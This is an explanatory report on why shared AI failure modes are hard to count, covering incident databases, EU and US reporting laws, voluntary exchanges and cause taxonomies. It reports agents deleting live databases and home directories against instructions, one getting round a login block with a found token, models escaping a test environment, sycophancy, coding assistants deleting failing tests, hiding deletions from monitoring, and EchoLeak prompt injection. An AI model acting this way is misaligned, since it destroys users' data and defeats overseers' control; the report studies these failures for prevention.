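Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that a program's reliability depends on the environment in which it is used. How much two programs' failures overlap also depends on the environment, so test results predict reliability and overlap in use only if the tests resemble the tasks that users bring.

In the two-input example above, input 2 was hard for method A and made up half of all inputs. Suppose that example was a benchmark, and that input 2 makes up only 1% of real use. Two method-A programs would then both fail on 0.046% of real tasks, compared with 1.81% of benchmark tasks. But the real rate is 3.3 times what it would be if the programs failed independently, up from 1.8 times on the benchmark. So neither the joint failure rate nor its ratio to the independent rate carries over from the benchmark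 to real use, even though the programs are the same. Malicious users make the real mix of inputs even harder to predict, because an attack that works on one developer's model often works on others.

Most of the measurements also concern wrong answers to questions with known solutions. Deleting a failing test is a different kind of failure, and these measurements don't show how often several developers' coding assistants would do it. Deployed systems have instructions, tools and filters that the tested models lacked. These could catch a shared error, or introduce a new one if developers use the same filter.

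In deployment there is usually no answer key, so shared errors are hard to count, even for a customer who uses two models. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* offers a partial solution in which an auditor asks both models about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they share an error, and the auditor can see this without knowing the right answer. In the paper's tests of written answers, this method detected between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes. It can't detect cases in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because these look the same as two models agreeing on the truth.

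## What public AI incident databases record and what they miss

The main public records of AI failures in actual use are a handful of incident databases, which volunteers, researchers and the OECD have compiled mostly from news reports. They contain thousands of entries but leave out most of what the nuclear exchange collects, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate. They can still help answer some simpler questions about shared failures.

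### How an event becomes a record

The AI Incident Database (AIID) relies on people who read about an AI failure and send in the article. By mid-2026 it held 1,460 incidents. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 123 named contributors had made 84% of the 5,866 submissions, and that most contributors send in what they happen to come across. The number of incidents in the database therefore depends partly on how much time those 123 people have.

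An editor then decides whether the article describes a new event. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) requires a specific event, an identifiable AI system, harm or near harm, and adequate evidence. The AI must also have contributed to the harm. To judge this, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. Editors add any later lawsuit or regulator's notice about the same event to the existing record.

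Editors match articles to events by hand, which can be difficult. In *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025) give the example of an Amazon warehouse robot that punctured a can of bear repellent. One headline gave the number of workers treated as 54, while another gave the number hospitalized as 24. The version of the database they used had 3,805 reports on 815 incidents, so counting articles would have overstated the number of incidents nearly fivefold.

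The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) automatically identifies and classifies AI incidents from news articles. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents (which led to harm), hazards (which plausibly could have) and unrelated news. Another model summarises each event from three articles and checks whether the monitor already includes it.

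By mid-2026 AIM had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, far more than the AIID, partly because AIM records some events more than once. It collects articles about an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that it is likely to record later articles as separate events. Since lawsuits and investigations often make the news months after the harm, a single death can produce several entries.

The AIAAIC repository began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI and is now a public resource, according to OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. Anyone can submit a case for review. AIAAIC especially seeks cases of demonstrable harm and cases where a lack of transparency contributed to a backlash, according to its submission form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*. Some entries are therefore controversies about systems that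 worked as intended. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) used 1,478 entries from the repository in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker, which the MIT AI Risk Repository runs, contains only incidents from the AIID. It reclassifies them by cause, type of risk and severity of harm, and gives a confidence level for each classification.

The databases also overlap because they draw on much of the same news. Popchanovska and colleagues combined entries from the AIID, AIAAIC and AIM without removing duplicate events. This matters less for their purpose of classifying how organisations respond to incidents, but anyone estimating a rate from the combined total would count some failures two or three times.

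### A registry for AI agents

An AI agent is a system that acts through tools, for example by running code or sending email. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes a database of agent failures as of September 2026. The database covers systems that took an action, became the target of an AI-specific attack, or gave a person output to act on. It excludes deepfakes, biased outputs and most cases in which someone merely tricked a chatbot into writing something it shouldn't.

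Kumar and colleagues searched 17 types of source, including the existing databases, security advisories and court records. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records. Each record has a source they could retrieve and a supporting word-for-word quotation. They also recorded how each event became public and whether it harmed anyone.

| How the event became public | Records | Records with actual harm |
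|---|---|---|
| Someone observed an attack or attempted attack in use | 110 | 92 |
| The system failed without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| A researcher or vendor disclosed a vulnerability | 199 | 2 |
| Researchers demonstrated an attack | 86 | 3 |

Overall, 38% of the records involve actual harm, but this figure depends mostly on how many vulnerabilities security researchers chose to publish. Those choices can also make one type of system look more dangerous than another. Among generative systems that took the harmful action themselves, 54% of the records on fully autonomous systems involve harm, compared with 8% for assistants. But disclosures and demonstrations almost never involve harm, and they make up 76 of the 83 assistant records and 26 of the 59 records on fully autonomous systems. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the full catalogue so that every group had the same mix of sources,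 the figures were 45% for fully autonomous systems and 42% for assistants.

Although the paper is subtitled *Toward Preventing Repeated AI Agent Failures*, it doesn't count how many failures recurred at different developers. In 92 of the failures, there was no attacker. In one of these, from July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions not to change anything. Kumar and colleagues compared the registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests for agents, and found that every test involves an attacker. Developers who relied on InjecAgent would therefore all miss failures like Replit's.

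Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells security products for AI agents, which they acknowledge as a conflict of interest. Their results also depend heavily on a few publishers. Without the ten websites that supplied the most records, the share of harmful events among generative systems that acted would rise from 24% to 40%.

### One incident or many

Suppose a flaw in developer A's model makes customer-service chatbots at 40 companies give bad advice, which costs 3,000 people money. Developer B's model has three unrelated flaws, each of which harms one customer of one company. Which developer has had more incidents depends on whether we count flaws, affected companies or people harmed.

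| What the analyst counts | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws | 1 | 3 |
| Companies whose customers the flaws harmed | 40 | 3 |
| People harmed | 3,000 | 3 |

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) lists how to count incidents as an unsettled question. The right answer depends on the purpose. To estimate how often developers share failure modes, an analyst should count each flaw once per developer and record the number of people harmed separately. Otherwise, one flaw that harmed many people could outweigh everything else in the data. Nuclear analysts made a similar choice when they adopted the alpha-factor model, which counts events instead of failed components.

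The AIID's rules are instead designed to help people find cases. Editors may create one record for a fraud campaign and another for a notable victim of the same campaign. This makes both easier to find, but it counts the victim's case twice.

The AIID also has a category for repeated failures, called variants, but none for failure modes shared across developers. A variant is a separate event with the same AI system, a similar cause and similar harm, so a flaw that recurs in a second developer's system can't normally be one. Editors can link the two events as "related incidents", but Atherton and McGregor caution that such a link does not prove a common cause.

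Records also vary widely in how much harm they represent. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for cases in which chatbots encouraged users to harm themselves or failed to discourage them, and found two incidents in 2024 and 12 in 2025. When they estimated the number of cases within each record, the total rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from two records. One concerned an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other concerned an assessment of harmful chatbot characters on several platforms.

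### How press attention distorts the comparison

Even with a consistent way of counting, the number of recorded incidents depends on three things:

recorded incidents = exposure × failure rate × chance that a failure reaches the database

Mengesha and colleagues describe six steps that a failure has to pass before it appears in a database. Someone must notice the harm, recognise that AI contributed, make a record and report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the event must fit its definition. If four-fifths of the failures that reached each step passed it, 26% would enter the database, and if half did, fewer than 2% would.

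Public AI incident databases are most likely to record sudden, dramatic harm to people who speak English and can attract attention. They are unlikely to record a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain neighbourhoods in a country with little press coverage. Failures at well-known companies are also more likely to be recorded because those companies attract more reporters.

| | Popular developer | Obscure developer |
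|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1 billion | 100 million |
| Harmful failures per million uses | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful failures | 1,000 | 100 |
| Share that reach a database | 5% | 1% |
| Recorded incidents | 50 | 1 |
| Recorded incidents per million uses | 0.05 | 0.01 |

If two developers' AI systems are equally safe, but one is used ten times as much and its failures are five times as likely to be reported, that system would be expected to have 50 times as many recorded incidents. After dividing by use, it would still look five times as dangerous. To correct for this, an analyst would also need to know what share of each developer's failures goes unreported.

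Press attention can also hide shared failures. Suppose a flaw in both systems causes 100 of the popular developer's failures and ten of the obscure developer's. If each failure reaches the database independently, the chance that at least one does is 99% for the popular developer but only 10% for the obscure one. About nine times in ten, the database would show the flaw only at the popular developer, and a regulator might then write to that company alone.

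Trends are also easy to misread. When Mengesha and colleagues searched AIM for chatbots and self-harm, they found eight entries for the United States in 2024 and 77 in 2025. Most were duplicates, lawsuits or articles about the general problem. Removing the duplicates and general articles left one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025.

They also tried to estimate the true numbers from OpenAI's published percentages, the number of ChatGPT users, and ChatGPT's share of web traffic to AI services. By their estimate, harmful responses rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, while conversations in which Americans raised suicide or self-harm with a chatbot rose from 4 million to 12 million. The share of these conversations with a harmful response would then have fallen from 60% to about 33%, while the raw AIM count rose almost tenfold over the same period.

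The estimate is rough because it applies OpenAI's results to every company's chatbots. Those results also come from conversations that OpenAI described as challenging, so both percentages are probably too high. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for uncertainty, they found only a 59% probability that harm per conversation had fallen while use had grown. But the calculation shows how much a raw count can differ from a rate.

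The OECD notes on its website that AI incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. This share can't be used as a failure rate either, because coverage of many product launches in a year would lower it even if the products were no safer. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* more sensibly uses the same data to study which risks receive more or less coverage.

### What is missing compared with the nuclear exchange

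The table compares the four databases that collect their own events with what an estimate of shared failure needs. The MIT tracker has the same gaps in coverage as the AIID.

| What an estimate needs | AIID | AIM | AIAAIC | Agent Incident Registry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A consistent unit | Events, with some overlap between records | News events, with many duplicates | Incidents and controversies | Events, campaigns and vulnerabilities |
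| Exposure | No | No | No | No |
| Systems that did not fail | No | No | No | No |
| Technical cause | Optional | Only what the news reports contain | Type of technology, but no standard field for cause | Trigger and mechanism, if the source gives them |
| Model and version | Product or model, if known | Only what the news reports contain | Name of the system | Vendor and affected product |
| Near misses | Only if something outside the system prevented harm | Hazards | Events with potential harm | Vulnerabilities, demonstrations and some near misses |

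The most basic gap in AI incident databases is the lack of exposure data. None has an equivalent of the nuclear data exchange's observed populations, which would include systems that ran for a year without trouble. This data would be hard to collect from news reports because they rarely cover systems that work normally.

The AIID records only some near misses. If a warehouse robot starts to move dangerously and a worker cuts the power, the AIID's editors would count a near miss, but if the robot detects the fault and stops itself, they usually would not. This rule is reasonable for a record of harm, but it excludes some of the most useful events for a study of redundancy, in which one safeguard failed and another worked. Many of the partial failures in the nuclear exchange would not count by the AIID's standard.

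Other shared failures fall outside the AIID's scope for similar reasons. If a developer finds during testing that its coding assistant deletes failing tests, the public will probably never hear of it. Even if it became public, the AIID would normally leave it out because the error never got past testing. Atherton and McGregor also exclude service outages, however many users lose access, unless someone documents a serious consequence. The Cloudflare fault would not qualify merely because it interrupted both ChatGPT and Claude.

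News reports seldom explain why a system failed. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 750 incidents and concludes that some uncertainty about causes and technical details is unavoidable. The AI Incident Database offers several schemes for classifying causes and harms, but Sidhu and colleagues report that nobody has applied any of them to the whole database. The Agent Incident Registry asks for more technical detail, but its sources often lack it. For 390 of its 487 records, the sources don't show whether a safeguard held or failed.

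The developer is often unknown as well. When a lawyer files a brief with invented citations, the court may never learn which AI tool produced them, and the AIID's editors rightly refuse to guess. Atherton and McGregor also warn that a system from 2022 may differ technically from one with the same name in 2026, so two failures under one name may have come from different models.

Finally, AIID editors date an incident by when the harm occurred or, if they can't find that out, by the date of a lawsuit or news article. These dates don't show whether two developers had a flaw at the same time. Popchanovska and colleagues point out that companies usually keep engineering fixes and retraining private, so it is even harder to tell when a flaw ended than when it began.

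### What the databases can answer

These databases don't provide failure rates, but they were designed for other purposes. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that hosted an early version of the AIID, presented it as a way to help researchers and developers avoid repeating bad outcomes. A developer can do that without a failure rate, since one clear account of a failure can be enough to suggest a test. Atherton and McGregor themselves tell researchers not to compare safety using incident counts unless they have data on exposure and account for biases in coverage.

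Mengesha and colleagues argue that the counts are a lower bound, because so many failures go unreported that even a database with some duplicates probably contains fewer incidents than occurred. This is plausible for most types of harm, but less so for rare, heavily covered events such as fatal crashes. The press may report nearly all of them, so duplicates could push the count above the true number. A lower bound can also be too low to be useful. In the self-harm example, the individual AIM cases for 2025 add up to four, while the estimate is 4 million.

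A lower bound on incidents also does not give a lower bound on the share of failures that have a common cause. Suppose developers' systems have 100 failure modes, ten of which are shared by several developers. Shared failure modes have more chances to make the news, so a database might contain five of those ten and nine of the other 90. The shared fraction would then appear to be 5 in 14, or 36%, instead of 10%. But if the database records most shared flaws at only one developer, as in the earlier example, the fraction will look too small. An analyst who doesn't know which effect is stronger can't tell whether the estimate is too high or too low.

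The databases are much better at showing that a type of failure has occurred at more than one company. If reliable records describe it at three companies, at least three have had it, no matter how many other cases went unreported. For example, the AIID records on chatbots and self-harm are good evidence that the problem is not confined to one company. They include a warning about Character.AI, OpenAI's statement about its own users and an assessment of characters on several other platforms.

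Similar failures in different developers' systems are not yet evidence of a shared failure mode, which requires the same cause. One chatbot might respond badly because its developer trained it to agree with users, and another because its safeguards weaken in long conversations. Investigators can't tell from news reports which cause applies, but they can use the reports to identify which companies to ask. The reports are also useful to a developer that has had no such failure. Before releasing a coding agent, for instance, it could read the Replit record and test whether its own agent obeys an instruction to leave a live database alone.

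## What AI developers must report and what they exchange voluntarily

Regulators, unlike journalists, can make a developer explain a failure. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require some AI developers to report serious incidents, and the reports could supply causes and dates that the public databases lack. But the laws apply almost entirely to failures that have already done severe harm. Developers also exchange some information voluntarily, mainly about security.

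### The European Union

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. The first, in Article 73, covers AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, score borrowers or act as safety components in certain products. The provider, usually the developer, must report every "serious incident". As Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, this means an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

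- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider must report the incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if someone has died. The limit is two days if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure or harmed people's collective interests in several EU countries. The report goes to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened, and the provider may send an incomplete version first. The provider must then investigate, and it must tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause.

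The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists misclassifications, drops in accuracy and temporary downtime as examples of incidents or malfunctions. Providers must report them only if they lead to one of the four harms. In discussing fundamental rights, the Commission defends this filter on the grounds that it spares authorities information that needs no action. An analyst of shared failures would want that information most. The filter is also hard to reconcile with one of the Commission's stated aims, to spot harmful patterns early.

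When the European Commission published the draft, it expected the duty to apply from August 2026 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). In July 2026, however, the European Union adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The law did not postpone Article 73, but that article can have little effect before the rules that define a high-risk system apply. Most systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their developers significantly change the design.

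Banks, medical device makers and critical infrastructure operators already have to report incidents under other laws, so Article 73 mostly requires them to report only breaches of fundamental rights. If one flawed model caused failures at a hospital, a bank and a power company, three different authorities could each receive only one of the reports.

The second duty, in Article 55, is more relevant to the leading AI developers. It covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are the most capable ones. Their providers must report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. The AI Office gained the power to enforce this on 2 August 2026 and sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

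The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which developers can sign to help show that they comply, sets more precise deadlines. These match the deadlines in Article 73, plus a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches. The first report covers the dates of the incident, the harm, the chain of events, the model and the company's response. The company must update the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it. By then, the company must have provided a root-cause analysis that describes the model's inputs and outputs and any safeguards that failed.

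These reports will come closer to a nuclear event record than anything in the public databases. But they have no standard codes for causes, and they record the date of the incident rather than that of the underlying flaw. A company may also describe several similar incidents in one report, so the number of reports may not match the number of incidents.

Root causes may be hard to compare too. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) pointed out that the EU had not explained how developers should analyze them. It gives the example of an update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI could say only that several changes, which had each looked beneficial, might together have caused the problem. Two developers whose models have the same flaw could easily report different causes. According to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents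 involving AI models*, the Commission has since published a form for these reports. The form should at least make them more consistent.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told the public and the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. If OpenAI had stopped the models before they reached another company, the escape would probably have been only a near miss. The Act also excludes research and testing on models before their release, which could make it unclear whether developers must report incidents with models they never release.

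### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers frontier models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. All developers of such models have to report incidents, as the law firm ZwillGen notes, although some of the law's other duties apply only to large companies. Sidhu and colleagues list the four kinds of "critical safety incident" that a developer must report:

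- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

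SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only the fourth category can apply before anyone suffers harm.

Developers have 15 days to report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* gives a shorter limit of 24 hours for imminent threats to the public. The statute, as published by CounselStack, requires a report to include only the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model, so a developer can comply without giving a cause. The California Legislature also lets members of the public report incidents, which could bring in some that a developer missed or did not disclose.

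New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. An earlier version covered incidents linked to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but Sidhu and colleagues report that the final version adopts California's definition. Governor Kathy Hochul announced in December 2025 that developers would have 72 hours to report an incident to the state, and that a new office in the Department of Financial Services would oversee the developers.

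The federal government may interfere with both laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order did not invalidate either law. That would take a court ruling or an act of Congress.

| | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | National authority, or the AI Office if the provider also made the underlying model | 2, 10 or 15 days | December 2027 or August 2028 |
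| Code of Practice | Signatories with the most capable general-purpose models | AI Office, and national authorities where applicable | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | AI Office can enforce the Act's duty since August 2026 |
| SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | New York State | 72 hours | January 2027 |

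### A database deleted and restored

Suppose a developer sells a coding agent built on its own frontier model. An online shop in Belgium tells the agent to leave its live database alone, and the agent deletes it anyway. The shop restores everything from a backup six hours later. The developer investigates and finds a flaw in its training method that other developers may well share.

Under Article 73, the developer would not have to report this even after 2027, because an ordinary coding agent is not a high-risk system. If the agent were part of a high-risk recruitment system, the incident would have to be reported only if it caused one of the four harms. Under the draft guidance, whether harm to property is serious depends partly on whether the owner can still use the property and restore it to its former state, as a shop with a good backup can.

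The backup matters even more for critical infrastructure, because a disruption must be irreversible to qualify as a serious incident. One of the Commission's examples is the loss of essential records that nobody can reliably restore. If the provider still doesn't know after two days whether it can recover the records, it should file an initial report, so a slow restoration could lead to a report that a quicker one would have avoided.

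The Code of Practice covers the model behind the agent, but it is hard to call the deletion a serious cybersecurity breach because it caused no serious harm and the agent used access that the shop had given it. The AI Office could still learn of the Belgian deletion, but only if the same agent later caused a serious incident in which somebody else was seriously harmed. The developer's report on that incident should include any patterns the developer could reasonably connect to it, including data on near misses.

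California and New York would not receive a report either, because nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. Even if the agent lied to the shop about what it had done, that would not count, because the relevant category covers only models that deceive their developer.

Small changes to the story give different results.

| What happens | Article 73, once it applies | Code of Practice | California and New York |
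|---|---|---|---|
| The shop restores its data | No report | No report | No report |
| The shop has no backup and loses its data for good | No report | Perhaps, if lost data count as serious harm to property | No report |
| The customer is a hospital, and a patient dies because records are missing | No report, unless the agent is part of a high-risk system | Report within 10 days | Perhaps, if disobeying an instruction counts as loss of control |
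| The agent hides the deletion from its developer's monitoring, and the shop restores its data | No report | No report | Report only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |

Laws not written for AI might do better. If the customer were a power company, the EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, would require it to report any incident that caused severe disruption or could have caused it, with a first warning due within 24 hours. But the power company, not the developer, would file the report, and would send it to a cybersecurity authority that has no particular reason to ask which other AI models have the same flaw.

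### What a harm threshold leaves out

In the example, the shop's backup determined whether the deletion was reportable, although the backup had nothing to do with the flaw in the agent. If one developer's customers keep better backups than another's, that developer will have fewer deletions to report, even if both developers' agents delete databases equally often.

A harm threshold also makes it hard to see that several developers have the same flaw. Suppose five developers have it, and each one's agent deletes 40 live databases a year. Customers restore 95% of them, and one in ten of the remaining losses is serious enough to report. Each developer then files a report about once every five years. If these incidents occur independently, there is only a 22% chance that at least two developers will file a report in a given year. A rule that covered every deletion would reveal the flaw at all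 five developers within weeks.

A similar threshold would make the nuclear exchange far less useful, because most of its events are partial failures, and even a complete failure of a group of pumps may not hurt anyone.

There are reasonable arguments for the thresholds. A legal duty to report every malfunction would overwhelm a small office with paperwork, and developers would have to decide thousands of times a year whether an odd output counted as a malfunction. A pool could avoid this by asking for short, standardised records of minor failures and full investigations of only a few. The AI laws mostly require either a detailed report or none.

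### What developers exchange voluntarily

Developers can warn each other without a law requiring it. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced that all its members, then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern in frontier AI. Such an agreement can help show whether the same failure recurs across developers, because a developer that finds a way around its safeguards can ask the others to check theirs. It is less useful for estimating how common such failures are, because a warning doesn't come with exposure data.

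MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, started an AI incident-sharing scheme in October 2024. Organisations submit incident reports, and trusted participants receive anonymised versions. The scheme grew out of ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, so it is strongest on security. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a national centre, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure. Banks and electricity companies already have similar centres for ordinary cyberattacks.

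This emphasis on security is understandable, because competing companies still share an interest in keeping attackers out. But the coding agent's failure in the example involved no attacker, so a scheme built around threats could miss it, just as the laws would.

Developers can also test each other's models, without having to wait for an incident or rely on a competitor to report it. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results that August. Anthropic found that every model it tested from either company, except OpenAI's o3, was sycophantic to some degree, meaning it tended to agree with or flatter the user. Because the same team ran the same tests on both companies' models, it also knew the number of attempts, which incident reports almost never include.

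The exercise covered only two developers, and their models are now outdated. The companies also relaxed some of their external safeguards for the tests, so the failure rates would not apply to ordinary use. Even so, repeated tests of this kind would be a practical way to check whether a failure at one developer also occurs at others. If the developer of the coding agent gave its competitors a test based on the deleted database, each could run it in an afternoon.

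### Who could add the reports together

The European Commission is in the best position to combine reports from different developers. It will receive reports on general-purpose models through the AI Office, and national authorities must immediately notify it of serious incidents with high-risk systems. Under the Digital Omnibus, reports generally go straight to the AI Office if a developer builds a high-risk system on its own model. The Commission could notice when two developers report the same failure, but its plans for using the reports are less clear. The draft guidance covers the Commission's role in a single unfinished line about informing other authorities through an alert system, and neither the guidance nor the Code commits it to publishing totals.

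The Commission does not seem to have a full count of incidents yet. In November 2026, it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened and where the EU was affected (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The reports it had received probably did not answer the question, though it might have been checking figures it already had. That month, the AI Office also presented a review of technological developments, including incidents, to an advisory body, so it is evidently assembling some kind of overview.

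California has a clearer duty to publish. From January 2027, SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to produce an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. State officials may also pass individual reports to the federal government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York's new office is supposed to publish annual reports as well. The two states' figures will be comparable because they use the same definition, but adding them together could count some incidents twice, since a developer may have to report the same incident to both.

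The published totals will probably be very small, and a total of zero would mean only that no developer reported a catastrophe or something close to one. Aggregation could also remove the most useful detail, which is how many developers had incidents. Three incidents at one developer would produce the same total as one incident at each of three developers, but only the second pattern would suggest a shared failure mode.

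## A common coding scheme for AI failures

An analyst can recognise two developers' incidents as the same failure only if both developers describe them in the same terms. Four cases in which AI coding agents destroyed data show how much the choice of terms affects which incidents count as the same failure.

Two of the agents deleted a user's home directory, the folder that holds a person's own files. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes a November 2025 report in which Anthropic's Claude Code had mistakenly created a folder named with a tilde (~). When the agent later tried to delete that folder, the shell, the program that runs typed commands, interpreted the tilde as its abbreviation for the home directory. In July 2026, OpenAI's Codex did similar damage while running GPT-5.6. Thibault Sottiaux, a lead developer of Codex, said the model had tried to change HOME, the setting that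 tells programs where the home directory is, to a temporary folder. He said it then deleted the real home directory by mistake (quoted in Willison, 2026).

The other two agents destroyed company databases. One was the Replit agent, in July 2025. The other deleted the live database and backups of the software company PocketOS in nine seconds. It was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database*. eWeek's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After 'Guessing Instead Of Verifying'* explains that the agent ran into a login problem, looked for a way around it and found an access token in an unrelated file. PocketOS did not know that the token could delete live data, and nobody had to confirm the deletion.

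| Agent | Harm | Behaviour | Technical cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Personal files lost | Deleted the home directory | The shell expanded a tilde |
| Codex | Personal files lost | Deleted the home directory | The model mixed up HOME and a temporary folder |
| Cursor | Company database lost | Deleted live data with a token it had found | The token allowed too much, and the agent guessed what it was deleting |
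| Replit's agent | Company database lost | Deleted live data after instructions to change nothing | Unknown |

Grouping these cases by harm puts Cursor with Replit, even though an access token with narrower permissions would have saved PocketOS's data but might not have helped Replit's customer. Broader harm categories group even more cases together. For example, the OECD's monitor has a single entry for GPT-5.6, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), which covers both lost files and lost databases.

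Failures with different causes can share a coupling factor. Claude Code and Codex made different mistakes, but both work through a shell in which a tilde and HOME refer to the same folder and one short command can erase everything in it. A sandbox, an isolated area with no access to the user's other files, would have protected the users from both mistakes. If the pool recorded only causes, analysts would miss this common remedy.

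### What existing schemes classify

The harm framework from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) separates tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm, and harm that has happened from harm that may happen. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski et al., 2026) lists the framework's four requirements: someone harmed, a harmful event, an AI system and a direct link to that system's behaviour. The AI Incident Database (AIID) offers the framework as an optional set of fields, which editors have filled in inconsistently.

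MIT's causal taxonomy classifies events only by whether a human or an AI caused them, whether they did so intentionally, and whether it happened before or after deployment. It would probably classify all four deletions the same way, as events an AI caused unintentionally after deployment. The companion domain taxonomy has seven domains and 24 subdomains, but these describe types of risk, not technical causes. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses both taxonomies.

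The Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy covers technical causes. An analyst records what the system was for, how its developer built it and what went wrong. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) describes its first use, on 41 incidents, about an eighth of the AI Incident Database at the time. The analysts gave each incident 3.78 technical causes on average and marked just over half of all their labels as "potential" instead of "known", which seems honest because they were working from public reports. Pittaras and McGregor did not set minimum levels of agreement between analysts, leaving that for later versions.

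GMF lets analysts invent new labels, so in a pool one developer might write "reward hacking" where another writes "misspecified objective", and a search for one label would miss incidents filed under the other. Analysts also use the labels of earlier incidents with the same goal as a guide. This helps when evidence is thin, but it makes the records depend on each other. If the first analyst to label a coding agent's failure gets the cause wrong, later analysts may repeat the mistake, and the pool will appear to contain a shared failure mode.

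Ezell and colleagues designed their framework for AI agents. It divides causes into three kinds:

- system factors, such as training data or the software around the model
- contextual factors, such as an unclear task or a tool with too many permissions
- cognitive errors, meaning visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly

This scheme would separate the deletions better than the others. PocketOS's token is a contextual factor, and Codex's slip with HOME is an error in carrying out an action. Ezell and colleagues also list the evidence an investigator needs to test each explanation, such as activity logs and records of changes to the model. Their example is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in which hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal confidential data. From public information, they could suggest factors of all three kinds but not determine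 exactly how the attack succeeded.

Some causes fit more than one category. A badly designed reward, for example, can count as a system factor or a contextual one. Ezell and colleagues advise analysts to choose whichever category best helps them find a fix. This is good advice for a single investigation, but when incidents are pooled, two developers could file the same flaw under different categories.

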